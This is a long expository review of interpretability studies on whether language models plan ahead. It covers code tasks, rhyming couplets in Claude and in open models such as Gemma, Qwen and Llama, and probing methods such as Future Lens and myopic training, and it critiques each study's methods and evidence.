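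| Find the *n*th tetrahedral number | `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6` | 2 | `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1` |
| Form the largest number from a list of digits | Begins with `digits.sort()` | sort | A loop that returns the largest single digit |

In the first task, the model has written `sorted(marks` and must choose between a comma and a closing bracket. The comma is useful only if the model then specifies sorting by the second value, which Python numbers as 1. That "1" comes eight tokens after the comma. Without the features that promote "1", the model closed the bracket and the program sorted by the wrong value.

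The tetrahedral example is less convincing. The earliest feature assigned to the plan is at the word "find" in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". A feature at that position can depend only on the text up to "find", which doesn't include what the function must calculate, so it can't represent a plan for this formula. The study's appendix also lists "1", not "2", as the token whose features the researchers subtracted, and "1" already appears in the prompt. The largest-number example avoids the first problem because the feature for "sort" is active just before the code begins, after the whole task description.

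The method classified the model as planning on 13 tasks and improvising on 11. The researchers found no clear rule for which approach the model took. It could plan on one task and improvise on a similar one, and could switch between the two from one token to the next within a single program. It also improvised the rhyme in a couplet where Claude had planned it.

The remaining 36 tasks received neither label, so these figures do not show how often the model plans. The criteria can also miss a plan, because they require that subtracting the feature changes the next token. A model could keep that token the same and change only later ones.

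### The effect of instruction tuning

The same study compared the instruction-tuned model with the base model, which had been trained only to predict text. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It often had a plan even when it failed. In the tetrahedral task, features for both "2" and a minus sign were active, and the model wrote a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct one. In the largest-number task, it prepared for "max" instead of "sort" and never put the digits in order.

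The researchers conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of plan but does not create the ability to plan. However, with so few tasks, the ones that involved planning may just have been harder. The researchers also selected only tasks that the instruction-tuned model solved, so the base model could not have done better.

Hanna and Ameisen found that instruction tuning did not consistently help Qwen-3 models. Most of the base models were slightly better at choosing "an", but the instruction-tuned models were much better at choosing "is", a task that requires arithmetic, which is a focus of instruction tuning.

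## One line ahead: rhyming couplets in Claude

To choose between "a" and "an", a model needs information about a noun one word away. In a rhyming couplet, the second line has to end on a rhyme, and the words before it have to lead there. Lindsey and colleagues studied such couplets in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Maar and colleagues describe this work as the first study of implicit planning in poetry generation.

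The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The rhyme is the seventh word of the second line. If the model had improvised, as the researchers expected, it would have combined the sound of "grab it" with the idea of an animal that eats carrots only just before writing that word.

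### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The researchers traced an attribution graph back from "rabbit" to find out why the model wrote that word. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, in which one feature can contribute to many later layers. Important parts of the circuit were at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The path begins at "it", the last word of the first line. Features there activate others that represent rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et". At the line break, these activate features for whole words that could complete the rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit". After the model has written "starving", the features for these words strengthen others that make the model say "rabbit". The full graph also contains features for earlier sounds, such as the "ab" in "grab", which help match both syllables of the rhyme.

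The graph gives only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it in Claude itself. At the line break, they suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme, and injected features for other words and rhymes. Both changes strongly affected the probability of the final word. The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

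### Why the line break matters

The researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature that had played the same planning role in another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and the final word changed only when they did it at the line break.

Steering with the "green" feature worked only when the feature was added at the start of the line. If the feature merely made the model more likely to say "green", adding it just before the end should have worked at least as well. The result suggests that later positions use information from the line break about how the line will end.

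Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that this test used a single poem and that the paper reporting it gives no steering strength. Without that number, it is hard to know whether stronger steering at other positions would also have changed the rhyme. Jacopin adds that an effect at only one position does not by itself show planning, since a model that improvises could be sensitive only at the position next to the rhyme. In Claude, however, the sensitive position came well before the rhyme, and features for the planned word were already active there.

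### Changing the rest of the line

A plan should also affect the words that lead to the rhyme. To check this, Lindsey and colleagues traced a second graph from "like", the fourth word of the line. In this graph, the same "rabbit" features promote features that are usually active before comparisons such as "like a", and these make "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead.

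The researchers also let the model rewrite the whole line after an intervention, drawing 500 samples per experiment. The model restructured the line to lead to the new final word.

A broader test used 25 randomly chosen poems, into which the researchers injected the features for "rabbit" and "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They published these examples of success:

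| First line | Original second line | With "rabbit" injected | With "green" injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light, | Illuminating the peaceful night | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Nature's symphony, enchanting us all | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
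| Boxes of books, a reader's delight, | Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. |
| There once was a bot named Claude, | Whose responses were never flawed | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

In most of these lines, the earlier words lead naturally to the new ending. A meadow can be green, and pages that hop and bounce suit a rabbit. Three of the four "rabbit" lines use "like a", the kind of phrase that the "rabbit" features promoted in the original couplet. The ending fits less well in "helpful and green". One of the listed successes ends in "hare", so the 70% may include close synonyms.

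None of the new endings rhymes with its first line, so the injected word overrode the rhyme scheme. These lines are therefore better evidence of how the model follows a plan than of how it forms one. Suppressing "rabbit" in the original couplet reveals more about the model's own plans, because the model had activated the "rabbit" features itself.

### Rabbit to mouse in Claude Opus 4.6

Two later Anthropic studies used couplets again, with newer models and different tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave the carrot couplet to Claude Opus 4.6. Their autoencoder translated the activation at the line break into a written description, which they could edit and translate back into an activation.

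The description mentioned a rabbit several times and suggested endings such as "For that is the habit of a rabbit". But descriptions of this poem also referred to earlier text that did not exist, so the researchers had to check whether the rabbit was really part of the plan.

They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then converted the original and edited descriptions into activations and took the difference between them, Δ. At the line break, in one layer, they changed the model's activation *h* to

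*h* + *α*‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of the vector *h*. With *α* = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the original activation.

In one example, the second line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". When *α* was 0.5 or more, lines no longer ended in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, at roughly equal rates, but together they made up fewer than 80% of the lines. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated that the steering worked roughly 50% of the time. Some lines made little sense, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

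The researchers suggest the result may be mixed because the plan matters more in a different layer, because it is spread over several tokens, or because the autoencoder rebuilt it imperfectly. They also tried replacing the whole activation instead of adding to it. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" when done at the layer where the 2025 study had located the plan. The Haiku result supports the original finding because the replacement changed the rhyme at the same place without relying on transcoder features.

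The edit is weaker evidence of backward planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely. The published example also kept the words "His hunger was like a", which suit a mouse as well as a rabbit.

Another difficulty is that Opus 4.6 originally wrote the same second line as Claude 3.5 Haiku. The couplet had been public since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have memorized it in training. A memorized ending could still guide the words before it, but that would be weaker evidence that the model can plan a new line.

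### Fight to light in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which the original and replacement words both fit the rhyme. The first line was "The soldier marched into the night," and the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, showed "fight". The study's default model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

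The lens associates each word with a direction in the activations. The researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed along the directions for "fight" and "light", then swapped the two values and left everything else unchanged. The model then produced "morning" instead of "coming", and the line ended with "morning light".

This is clearer evidence of backward planning than the mouse edit, because a word before the rhyme changed to suit the new ending. But it does not completely rule out a simpler explanation. "Morning" and "light" are related in meaning, so adding the direction for "light" might directly make "morning" more likely, without any preparation for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen tested for such direct effects in their article task by holding other features fixed, and the same test would be useful here.

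The change also covers only a short distance, since "morning" comes right before the rhyme. The researchers swapped the values at every token position, so the experiment does not show that the representation at the start of the line caused the change. The model could have relied on a representation of "fight" that it formed or renewed closer to the end.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared their Jacobian lens with two older lenses on a set of poems. At the line break, the Jacobian lens recovered the planned rhyme much more reliably than the logit lens, and the other older lens found almost none. The reading of "fight" is therefore not an isolated case. But the researchers already knew which word to look for in each prompt, so the comparison does not measure how often the model plans.

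### Candidates without a known method of choice

The carrot couplet meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning. Features for "rabbit" at the line break helped produce that word seven words later, as well as the word "like" earlier in the line. The two newer studies support parts of this account, but neither tests the position, the final word and the intervening words as thoroughly.

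The original study also provides evidence that the model had more than one ending available. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the second line began, and suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a line that suited "habit". The suppression result is stronger evidence than the two active features alone, because it shows that the model could use the second candidate when the first was weakened.

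No one knows how Claude normally chooses between "rabbit" and "habit". In the Sokoban network, competing directions inhibit one another until one wins, and researchers can trace this process to particular weights. Researchers haven't found a comparable mechanism for Claude's rhymes. In the published graph, the features for both words have positive links to the features for saying "rabbit", perhaps because the words sound alike. But the graph was built to explain why the model said "rabbit", so it may leave out influences that would have favoured "habit".

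The word "carrot" may give "rabbit" an advantage before the line begins. Or the model might keep both endings available as it writes, with the words so far determining the choice. "Habit" fits poorly after "His hunger was like a starving". The graph for "like", the line's fourth word, suggests that "rabbit" already had more influence than "habit" by then, but it doesn't show when the choice was settled or whether the model had compared the two.

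These findings therefore do not demonstrate search. The Jacobian lens can show several words at once, but Gurnee and colleagues say it does not reveal how the concepts relate to one another. They also have not identified what causes a concept to enter the set the lens detects.

### How often Claude plans a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the transcoder may have missed these features, or the model may have improvised. The 70% success rate does not distinguish these possibilities, because it measures how often the model followed an injected word, which it might do even in poems where it would not normally plan.

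The most detailed evidence comes from very few examples, which the researchers chose from the prompts on which their method worked. They studied how Claude arrived at the word "like" in one couplet, and each later experiment reports a detailed edit to one couplet. Nobody has published an estimate of how often Claude plans across different rhymes, longer poems or other languages.

Outside researchers cannot repeat the full original study because both Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder are private. Lindsey, Ameisen, Batson and Pearce worked on all three Claude studies, so the newer results are not fully independent checks. Tests on open models have produced mixed results, and Jacopin found no planning at the line break in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Those models are probably much smaller than Claude, so this finding does not refute the original result.

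## Rhyming couplets in open models: why the results disagree

Three groups studied the couplet task on open models and reached different conclusions in 2026. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning, their term for latent planning, a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen find that Qwen-3 models plan very little when they complete couplets, even at 14 billion parameters. Ma and Rui tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that only Gemma-3-27B relies on rhyme information at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan appeared to be.

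The three groups' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. All three could change a model's rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line, but they disagree about whether this counts as planning and about how to test whether the earlier words in the second line lead up to the rhyme.

### Changing the rhyme from the first line

Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "light", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They built steering vectors from 85 of the lines in each family and tested them on the other 20, sampling a second line 50 times for each test line. They tried steering in every layer, at the last word of the first line and at the line break, and kept the combination of layer and position that worked best.

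Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models. When steered, most produced the target rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed worst without steering and produced the target rhyme much less often.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on 985 first lines about 43 topics, written by Qwen-3 32B. Qwen-3 14B completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme, or about 80% counting pairs that shared only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". Qwen-3 represents a rhyme such as "-ayed" in pieces, with some features for the vowel and others for the final consonant. At the end of the first line, the researchers multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for a different rhyme by 7. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

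For their patching experiments, Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines whose last words are close in meaning but differ in sound: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. Because the meanings are close, a patch is less likely to change the rhyme only by changing the topic. They sampled the second line 20 times per pair. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

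| Model | Switched by patching the last word | Switched by patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Replacing every layer's activation at the last word is close to changing the word in the prompt. A model that didn't plan, and used the last word only when producing the rhyme, would still rhyme with the altered sound, so the high figures for the last word are not evidence of planning.

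The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own. If the model uses a rhyme stored there, it must have stored it before the second line began. But it may have copied only the sound and not yet chosen a word.

### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

Probes can often detect the rhyme at the line break in models that do not use that information there. Ma and Rui compared probes at the line break with probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the line-break probes' largest accuracy advantage grew from 0.11 at 1B parameters to 0.38 at 27B. The largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also showed a clear advantage, but models in those families with up to 8B parameters did not.

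Ma and Rui also patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time. Patching the last word of the first line had a strong effect in the early layers, but the effect fell sharply around layer 30. Over the same layers, patching the line break became more effective, peaking at layer 33 of 62, where 63% of second lines switched to the other rhyme. They call this a handoff because the position that controls the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break.

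Attention heads seem to carry out the transfer. The researchers ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Three attend almost exclusively to that word, with weights of 0.95 or more. The researchers then replaced only the last word's activation, recorded the top-ranked heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an unaltered run. Outputs from five heads in layers 28 and 30 switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Replacing the outputs of random heads, of heads from a control set based on the comma, or of MLPs had no effect.

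These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only five pairs. The rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across the pairs, giving a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78% for the average. Adding more heads reduced the effect, to 32% with fifteen heads, and the researchers do not fully explain why. The evidence for the handoff is stronger than the evidence for the exact set of heads. When Ma and Rui repeated the test with steering vectors built from 1,000 first lines, steering at the line break produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases across layers 30 to 40. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering again worked only at the last word.

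Maar and colleagues found much the same pattern. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, a model that Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone does not determine whether a model uses the line break, since Gemma2 9B does and a 70B model does not. Tokenization alone does not explain the difference either. Gemma treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them, but the smaller Gemma3 models also separate them and do not use the line break.

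The "handoff" may be less clean than the word suggests. Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both while it wrote the second line. With both blocked, it could not complete the task well. With only one blocked, it still rhymed and planned well, though it scored highest on preparing for the rhyme when it could read both. When neither is blocked, the line break may be the main source in the later layers, but the model can use the last word instead if needed.

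### Smaller models and a corrected replication

Two papers by Jacopin extend the comparison to smaller models. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) originally reported that the finding about Claude's line break replicated in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin narrowed this claim in a correction in July 2026. Steering had worked at a single position, as in Claude, but that position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. Steering at that position would also affect a model that improvises its rhymes.

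In September 2026, Jacopin published a larger test on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, the prompt ended at the line break, and the model had to write the whole next line. Injecting a word's features at the line break made the model open the line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme six words later did not change.

These features were found by searching for ones that make a model say a particular word, so the search could have missed a plan stored in another form. Jacopin therefore also replaced the entire activation at the line break, in every layer, with one from a poem that required a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of about 1.4%.

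This result agrees with the near-zero figures that Ma and Rui report for small models. It does not rule out Maar and colleagues' claim that such models plan, because the last word of the previous line could still have influenced the words before the rhyme.

### Looking back as the line nears its end

Hanna and Ameisen used feature circuits to trace how Qwen-3 produces its rhymes. One couplet begins "Fury burns where calm once stayed," and the 14B model continued with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The circuit works as follows:

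1. At "stayed", the model activates features for the sound "-ayed" and for the end of a line of poetry.
2. It begins the second line with little sign of a plan for the rhyme.
3. As the line nears its end, other features that detect this become active. They lead attention heads to look back at the end of the first line.
4. The heads bring the rhyme features into the second line, where they stay active until the model writes "laid".
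5. The end-of-line features then cause the model to stop.

The researchers tested these steps on couplets that had rhymed correctly. When they suppressed the near-end features, all models above 0.6B rhymed less than 20% of the time. Suppressing the end-of-line features at the end of the first line had a similar effect. When they amplified the near-end features early in the line, models produced a rhyme more than two tokens too soon and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Redirecting the five most relevant attention heads away from the first line also reduced rhyming, but by less.

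This circuit is close to improvisation, although the model can attend back to the first line a few words before it reaches the rhyme. Maar and colleagues describe a related process in Gemma2 9B. Two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they make a significant difference only at certain positions, usually towards the end.

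One example shows how this can prepare for a rhyme. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering towards words that rhyme with "pain" changed the ending to "enduring sun and rain". The first word to change was "sun", two words before the rhyme. The model's score for "sun" was 2.6 below its score for "every" before steering and 5.48 above it after. Copying only the two heads' outputs from the steered run put it 4.61 above, 89% of the full change. In the four examples the researchers analysed, the two heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect.

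The example in which "sun and" prepares for "rain" looks like backward planning over two words, but the steering vector could have made "sun" more likely directly if some of the lines used to build it were about rain. The researchers chose these four examples from cases where steering strongly changed the predictions, so the examples do not show how often such preparation occurs.

### Whether the line prepares for its rhyme

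The strongest disagreement is about the words before the rhyme. In a regeneration test, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each completed couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", the model has no information that the next word should rhyme with "brick". If it still tends to produce a word that does, the remaining words must make that rhyme more likely.

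All 23 models chose the original rhyme family more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other families appeared. The models also chose the target family for lines written under steering at rates close to those for ordinary lines. This is the main evidence for the claim that planning is universal, because it concerns the words that lead to the rhyme and not just the rhyme.

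Shared topics could account for some of the result. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, so the second may mention stars and end in "light" even if the model never planned the rhyme. Steering reduces this problem by keeping the first line the same, but the steering vectors average over lines that may share topics as well as sounds. We also cannot tell from a score above chance how early the preparation begins, because the word just before the rhyme might account for most of the gain over chance.

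Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and compared two versions of the second, one written normally and one written while they steered the model towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from each version and had the model complete both under the same steering. The model found the new rhyme about equally often after both. If the steered version had been worded to lead up to that rhyme, the model should have found it more often there.

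The researchers then gave the models the steered text with steering turned off. The models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, so the changed words were often not enough to produce the new rhyme. With the normal text, the figure was close to 100%, but the researchers had selected couplets in which the model originally rhymed, which exaggerates the difference.

In the 8B and 14B models, steering nevertheless made lines diverge from the originals earlier than random sampling alone did. Information about the rhyme therefore affected the middle of the line, but the changes did not clearly set up the new ending. The larger models came closer to the expected pattern, so Hanna and Ameisen conclude only that *strong* backward planning is missing.

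The test can easily miss weak preparation for a rhyme. The model could still see the first line, and the steering pushed it towards the new rhyme whichever version of the line it had to complete. A model that can look back at the first line and fit a rhyme to many different lead-ins gains little from a slightly better one. The steering worked only about 40% of the time, and the rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so the model may never have formed a new plan for some of the "steered" lines.

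The regeneration test has the opposite bias. Only the line's own words can bring back the rhyme, so the score can rise if the model prepared even slightly, or if those words happen to be related in meaning to the rhyme. Both results could be correct if models often prepare a little, in the last few words, but rarely build a whole line around its ending. Maar and colleagues' models include the Qwen3 family, so different models cannot be the only reason the results disagree.

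### Planning for a particular word

Many words rhyme with "light", whereas Claude's features represented particular words, "rabbit" and "habit". Hanna and Ameisen found possible equivalents in a small minority of couplet circuits from the larger Qwen-3 models. They call them "say X" features, where X is the word the feature promotes. For example, a "say 'night'" feature was active before the model had finished writing "in the night". The model could use such a feature to plan a short phrase even if it does not plan the whole line.

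To test this, the researchers amplified the features while models continued fragments of children's stories, where no rhyme was needed. In one continuation without amplification, a girl saw a cat and started to follow it. With the "night" feature amplified, she "saw a cat in the night". Amplifying the "dream" feature led to phrases such as "recurring dream". The researchers then counted the outputs that made sense, contained the target word and had different preceding words to suit it. The proportion of such outputs rose with model size but reached only about 10% in the 14B model.

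The phrases suggest that a single feature can produce both a word and a suitable lead-in. They are weaker evidence that models use these features this way when writing couplets, because the researchers amplified the features to between three and seven times their original values and judged by hand whether the lead-in had adapted. Hanna and Ameisen describe their uncertainty as "rather high".

Maar and colleagues had limited success when they tried to steer models toward one of two words with the same rhyme. They built a vector from first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light", then applied it at the line break after a line ending in "tight". It changed the probability of a given ending by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. The test used a single first line, but it suggests that even the models that use the line break store the rhyme's sound there more reliably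 than a chosen word. The researchers think planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

### Where the disagreement comes from

| Study | Intervention | Test of the words before the rhyme | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Steering vectors at the last word or line break | Complete the line without its first line | Planning in all 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Amplified and suppressed features at the end of the first line | Compare steered and normal lead-ins under steering | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
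| Ma and Rui | Activation patching at each position | None | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break |

The clearest real difference between models is whether they store the rhyme at the line break. Patching and steering both show that Gemma-3-27B does and that the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models do not. A model could still plan ahead without using the line break, by storing the rhyme at the last word of the first line instead.

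Part of the disagreement is about definitions. When intervening at the last word changes the rhyme, Maar and colleagues say they have altered a representation of the planned rhyme. Ma and Rui describe such a result as the model "conditioning" on the rhyme word, meaning that it uses the word when it needs to. The intervention does not show when the model uses the information, so it cannot settle which description is right. Ma and Rui's patching also gives little evidence about backward planning, because their prompts supplied the first three words of the second line and they measured only the final rhyme.

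The claim that planning is universal therefore depends on the regeneration test. The claim is reasonable if planning means that the words near the end of a line tend to favour its rhyme, but not yet justified if planning means choosing an ending at the start and composing the line to reach it. The line-break results do not establish the stronger claim either, even for Gemma-3-27B, because the model could store a sound at the line break and not use it until the last few words.

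### An experiment that could decide between them

A decisive experiment would separate the model's use of the rhyme in the middle of the line from its use at the end. None of these studies did this, but a future study could combine their methods to do it.

Researchers could use many pairs of first lines like Ma and Rui's, such as one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear". While the model writes the middle of the second line after "fright", they would replace the activations at the end of the first line with those from the "fear" version. Just before the last word, they would restore the original activations. They would save the unfinished line and also have the model complete it without the first line, as in the regeneration test.

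If the model improvises, the brief exposure to "fear" should have little effect beyond the small difference in meaning between the two words. Once the first line is restored, the model would rhyme with "fright". If the model plans, it should write the middle of the line to lead to a word such as "appear". It would then choose that kind of word more often when completing the line without seeing the first line, even though the last step of the original run had access only to "fright" at the end of the first line.

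Interpreting the result would require two comparisons. The first would swap the activations only at the last word of the first line, only at the line break, or at both, to show which position supplies the plan. The second would swap them between two first lines that share a rhyme but differ slightly in meaning, to show how much of the effect comes from meaning.

Running the same prompts on Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3-27B would separate differences between models from differences between methods. Researchers could also remove the last two, three or four words of a line before regenerating them, instead of just the last one. The earliest point from which the regenerated line still tends to end with the planned rhyme would give an estimate of how far ahead the model plans.

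## Paragraphs and whole responses: how much of the text is decided in advance

A plan for a couplet covers one line. When writing a story or an essay, a model might also choose a character or the next paragraph's topic in advance. Researchers have mostly studied this by decoding, which means predicting features of the later text from the model's earlier hidden states. Decoding can show that information about the later text is present early, but not that the model has already decided what to write.

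### Reading the next few words from one hidden state

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examines how much a single hidden state reveals about tokens beyond the next one. The study used GPT-J-6B, a model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to produce "New", and the researchers tested whether it also contains information about "York" and "City".

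The researchers used linear probes to predict the later token from the hidden state. They also copied the state at "in" into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Please, tell me something about", and let the model continue. If the model then writes "New York City", the copied state must have carried that information. Ordinary prompts did not work very well, so the researchers also trained a prompt of ten artificial tokens for each layer to extract as much of the information as possible.

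With the trained prompts, accuracy on tokens after the next one reached more than 48%. A baseline that used only the frequencies of word pairs scored 20.1% on the second token. Accuracy on these later tokens peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy on the immediate next token peaked at the last layer. Accuracy on the second token was 26% when the model's confidence was below 30%, and 95% when it was above 90%.

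On names of several tokens, the accuracy was similar or slightly lower: 44% for the second token, 42% for the third and 37% for the fourth. So the result probably isn't due to names such as "New York", whose second word follows almost automatically from the first.

Two parts of the design probably make these figures too favourable. The researchers tested only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly, and those places are more predictable than average. Their formulas also give the model the original tokens in between, so when it has to produce "York", it has already received "New" and can work out part of the answer from that word. The linear probes did not have this help, and they beat the baseline by much less.

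The method also reaches only four tokens ahead, about the length of a phrase. Hanna and Ameisen note that Pal and colleagues do not describe their finding as planning.

### Why early states help with later words

Wu and colleagues investigated whether hidden states contain such information because of pre-caching, which helps predict only later tokens, or breadcrumbs, which also help predict the next token. A formula specifies exactly what their myopic training removes.

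Let ℓ<sub>j</sub> be the error in predicting the token after position *j*, and let *θ*<sub>i</sub> be the network's weights as used at position *i*. Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to the sum

Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j≥i</sub> ∂ℓ<sub>j</sub>/∂*θ*<sub>i</sub>

The terms where *j* > *i* train the computation at position *i* to reduce errors at later positions. Myopic training keeps only the terms where *j* = *i*. Later positions can still read the earlier hidden states, but training no longer shapes those states for later use. The resulting increase in error, called the myopia gap, measures how much the network gains from pre-caching.

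In the artificial task, each position *n* receives a random number *x*<sub>n</sub> and a switch that is on with probability *p*. If the switch is off, the network only has to output *x*<sub>n</sub>. If it is on, the network has to output

sin(10*x*<sub>n−1</sub>) + sin(10*x*<sub>n−2</sub>) + … + sin(10*x*<sub>n−10</sub>)

The sine of a number is therefore not needed at its own position but may be needed at any of the next ten. When *p* is 0.01, there is about a 90% chance (0.99<sup>10</sup>) that a given sine will never be needed. The ordinary network learned to compute it anyway. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network.

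Probes showed that after the first layer, the hidden state at each position contained the sine of that position's number but not those of earlier numbers. After the second layer, it contained the earlier ones too. Training can therefore teach a transformer to compute something in advance that it will probably never need. But a stored sine does not meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of a plan, because it is an intermediate result rather than a representation of something the model is going to write.

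For natural text, the researchers trained the smallest GPT-2 design, which has 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens.

| Training | Error on new text (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the error by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training. Myopic training, which does not train the model to prepare for later tokens, therefore kept about 94% of the benefit.

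The researchers also trained a network that read its earlier hidden states from the ordinary model and only had to predict the next token. It scored 3.26, which is 0.02 better than the ordinary model, so the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the present token to prepare for later ones. The myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a text and fell behind as the text got longer.

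To study the effect of size, Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap widened with size from 70 million parameters upwards. However, these models had already had ordinary training, because the researchers did not have enough data to train the larger ones from scratch. The measured gap could be too small if the models kept some of the preparation they had learned in ordinary training, or too large because a model with myopic training from the start might have found other ways to predict equally well.

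These passages are only a few sentences long, so the results cannot show whether models prepare whole paragraphs. The breadcrumbs explanation is compatible with planning, since the noun that determines the choice between "a" and "an" may itself be a breadcrumb.

### From the prompt to the response

Later researchers looked for information about much longer stretches of text. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong and colleagues (2025) asked models to write stories and probed the hidden states of the prompt for information about what the models would write. Hanna and Ameisen, who repeated part of this work, say it treats successful probing as latent planning.

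Hanna and Ameisen repeated one part of Dong and colleagues' study, the experiment in which a probe predicts which animal a model will add to a children's story. Their probe was a small network with 64 hidden units, and Dong and colleagues had found that larger probes did no better. For Llama-3 8B, which the original study also tested, Hanna and Ameisen's F1 scores were similar to the original ones.

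They also probed Qwen-3 models, which Dong and colleagues had not used. Probe scores were near 0.6 for the 8B and 32B models and below 0.5 for the others. If the four animals were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.25. The 14B model scored lower than the 8B model here, although it was much better at choosing "an" to suit an upcoming noun. If probe scores measured the ability to plan, one would expect results on the two tasks to agree better.

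According to Hanna and Ameisen, Pochinkov tried in *ParaScopes* (2025) to decode the topic of a model's next paragraph from the residual stream just before the paragraph began. The method belongs to a group called Patchscopes, which insert an activation into another prompt so that the model generates a description of its content. Pal and colleagues used the same idea when they copied a hidden state into an unrelated prompt.

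The line break before a paragraph is a sensible place to look for evidence of planning, because the model has processed all the earlier text and now has to start a new unit. But decoding the paragraph's topic from the model's activations there would not show that the model had prepared the rest of the paragraph. The topic also helps to predict the first word, so a model that prepared only for that word might still represent the topic.

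### Whether a predictable response is a planned one

Hanna and Ameisen's objection that earlier researchers looked only for a goal applies to both of these studies, and the way language models generate text strengthens it. In the animal experiment, the models always chose the most likely next token, so the prompt fully determined the response. In principle, a powerful enough probe could predict every word of the response by repeating the model's calculations, even if the model planned nothing.

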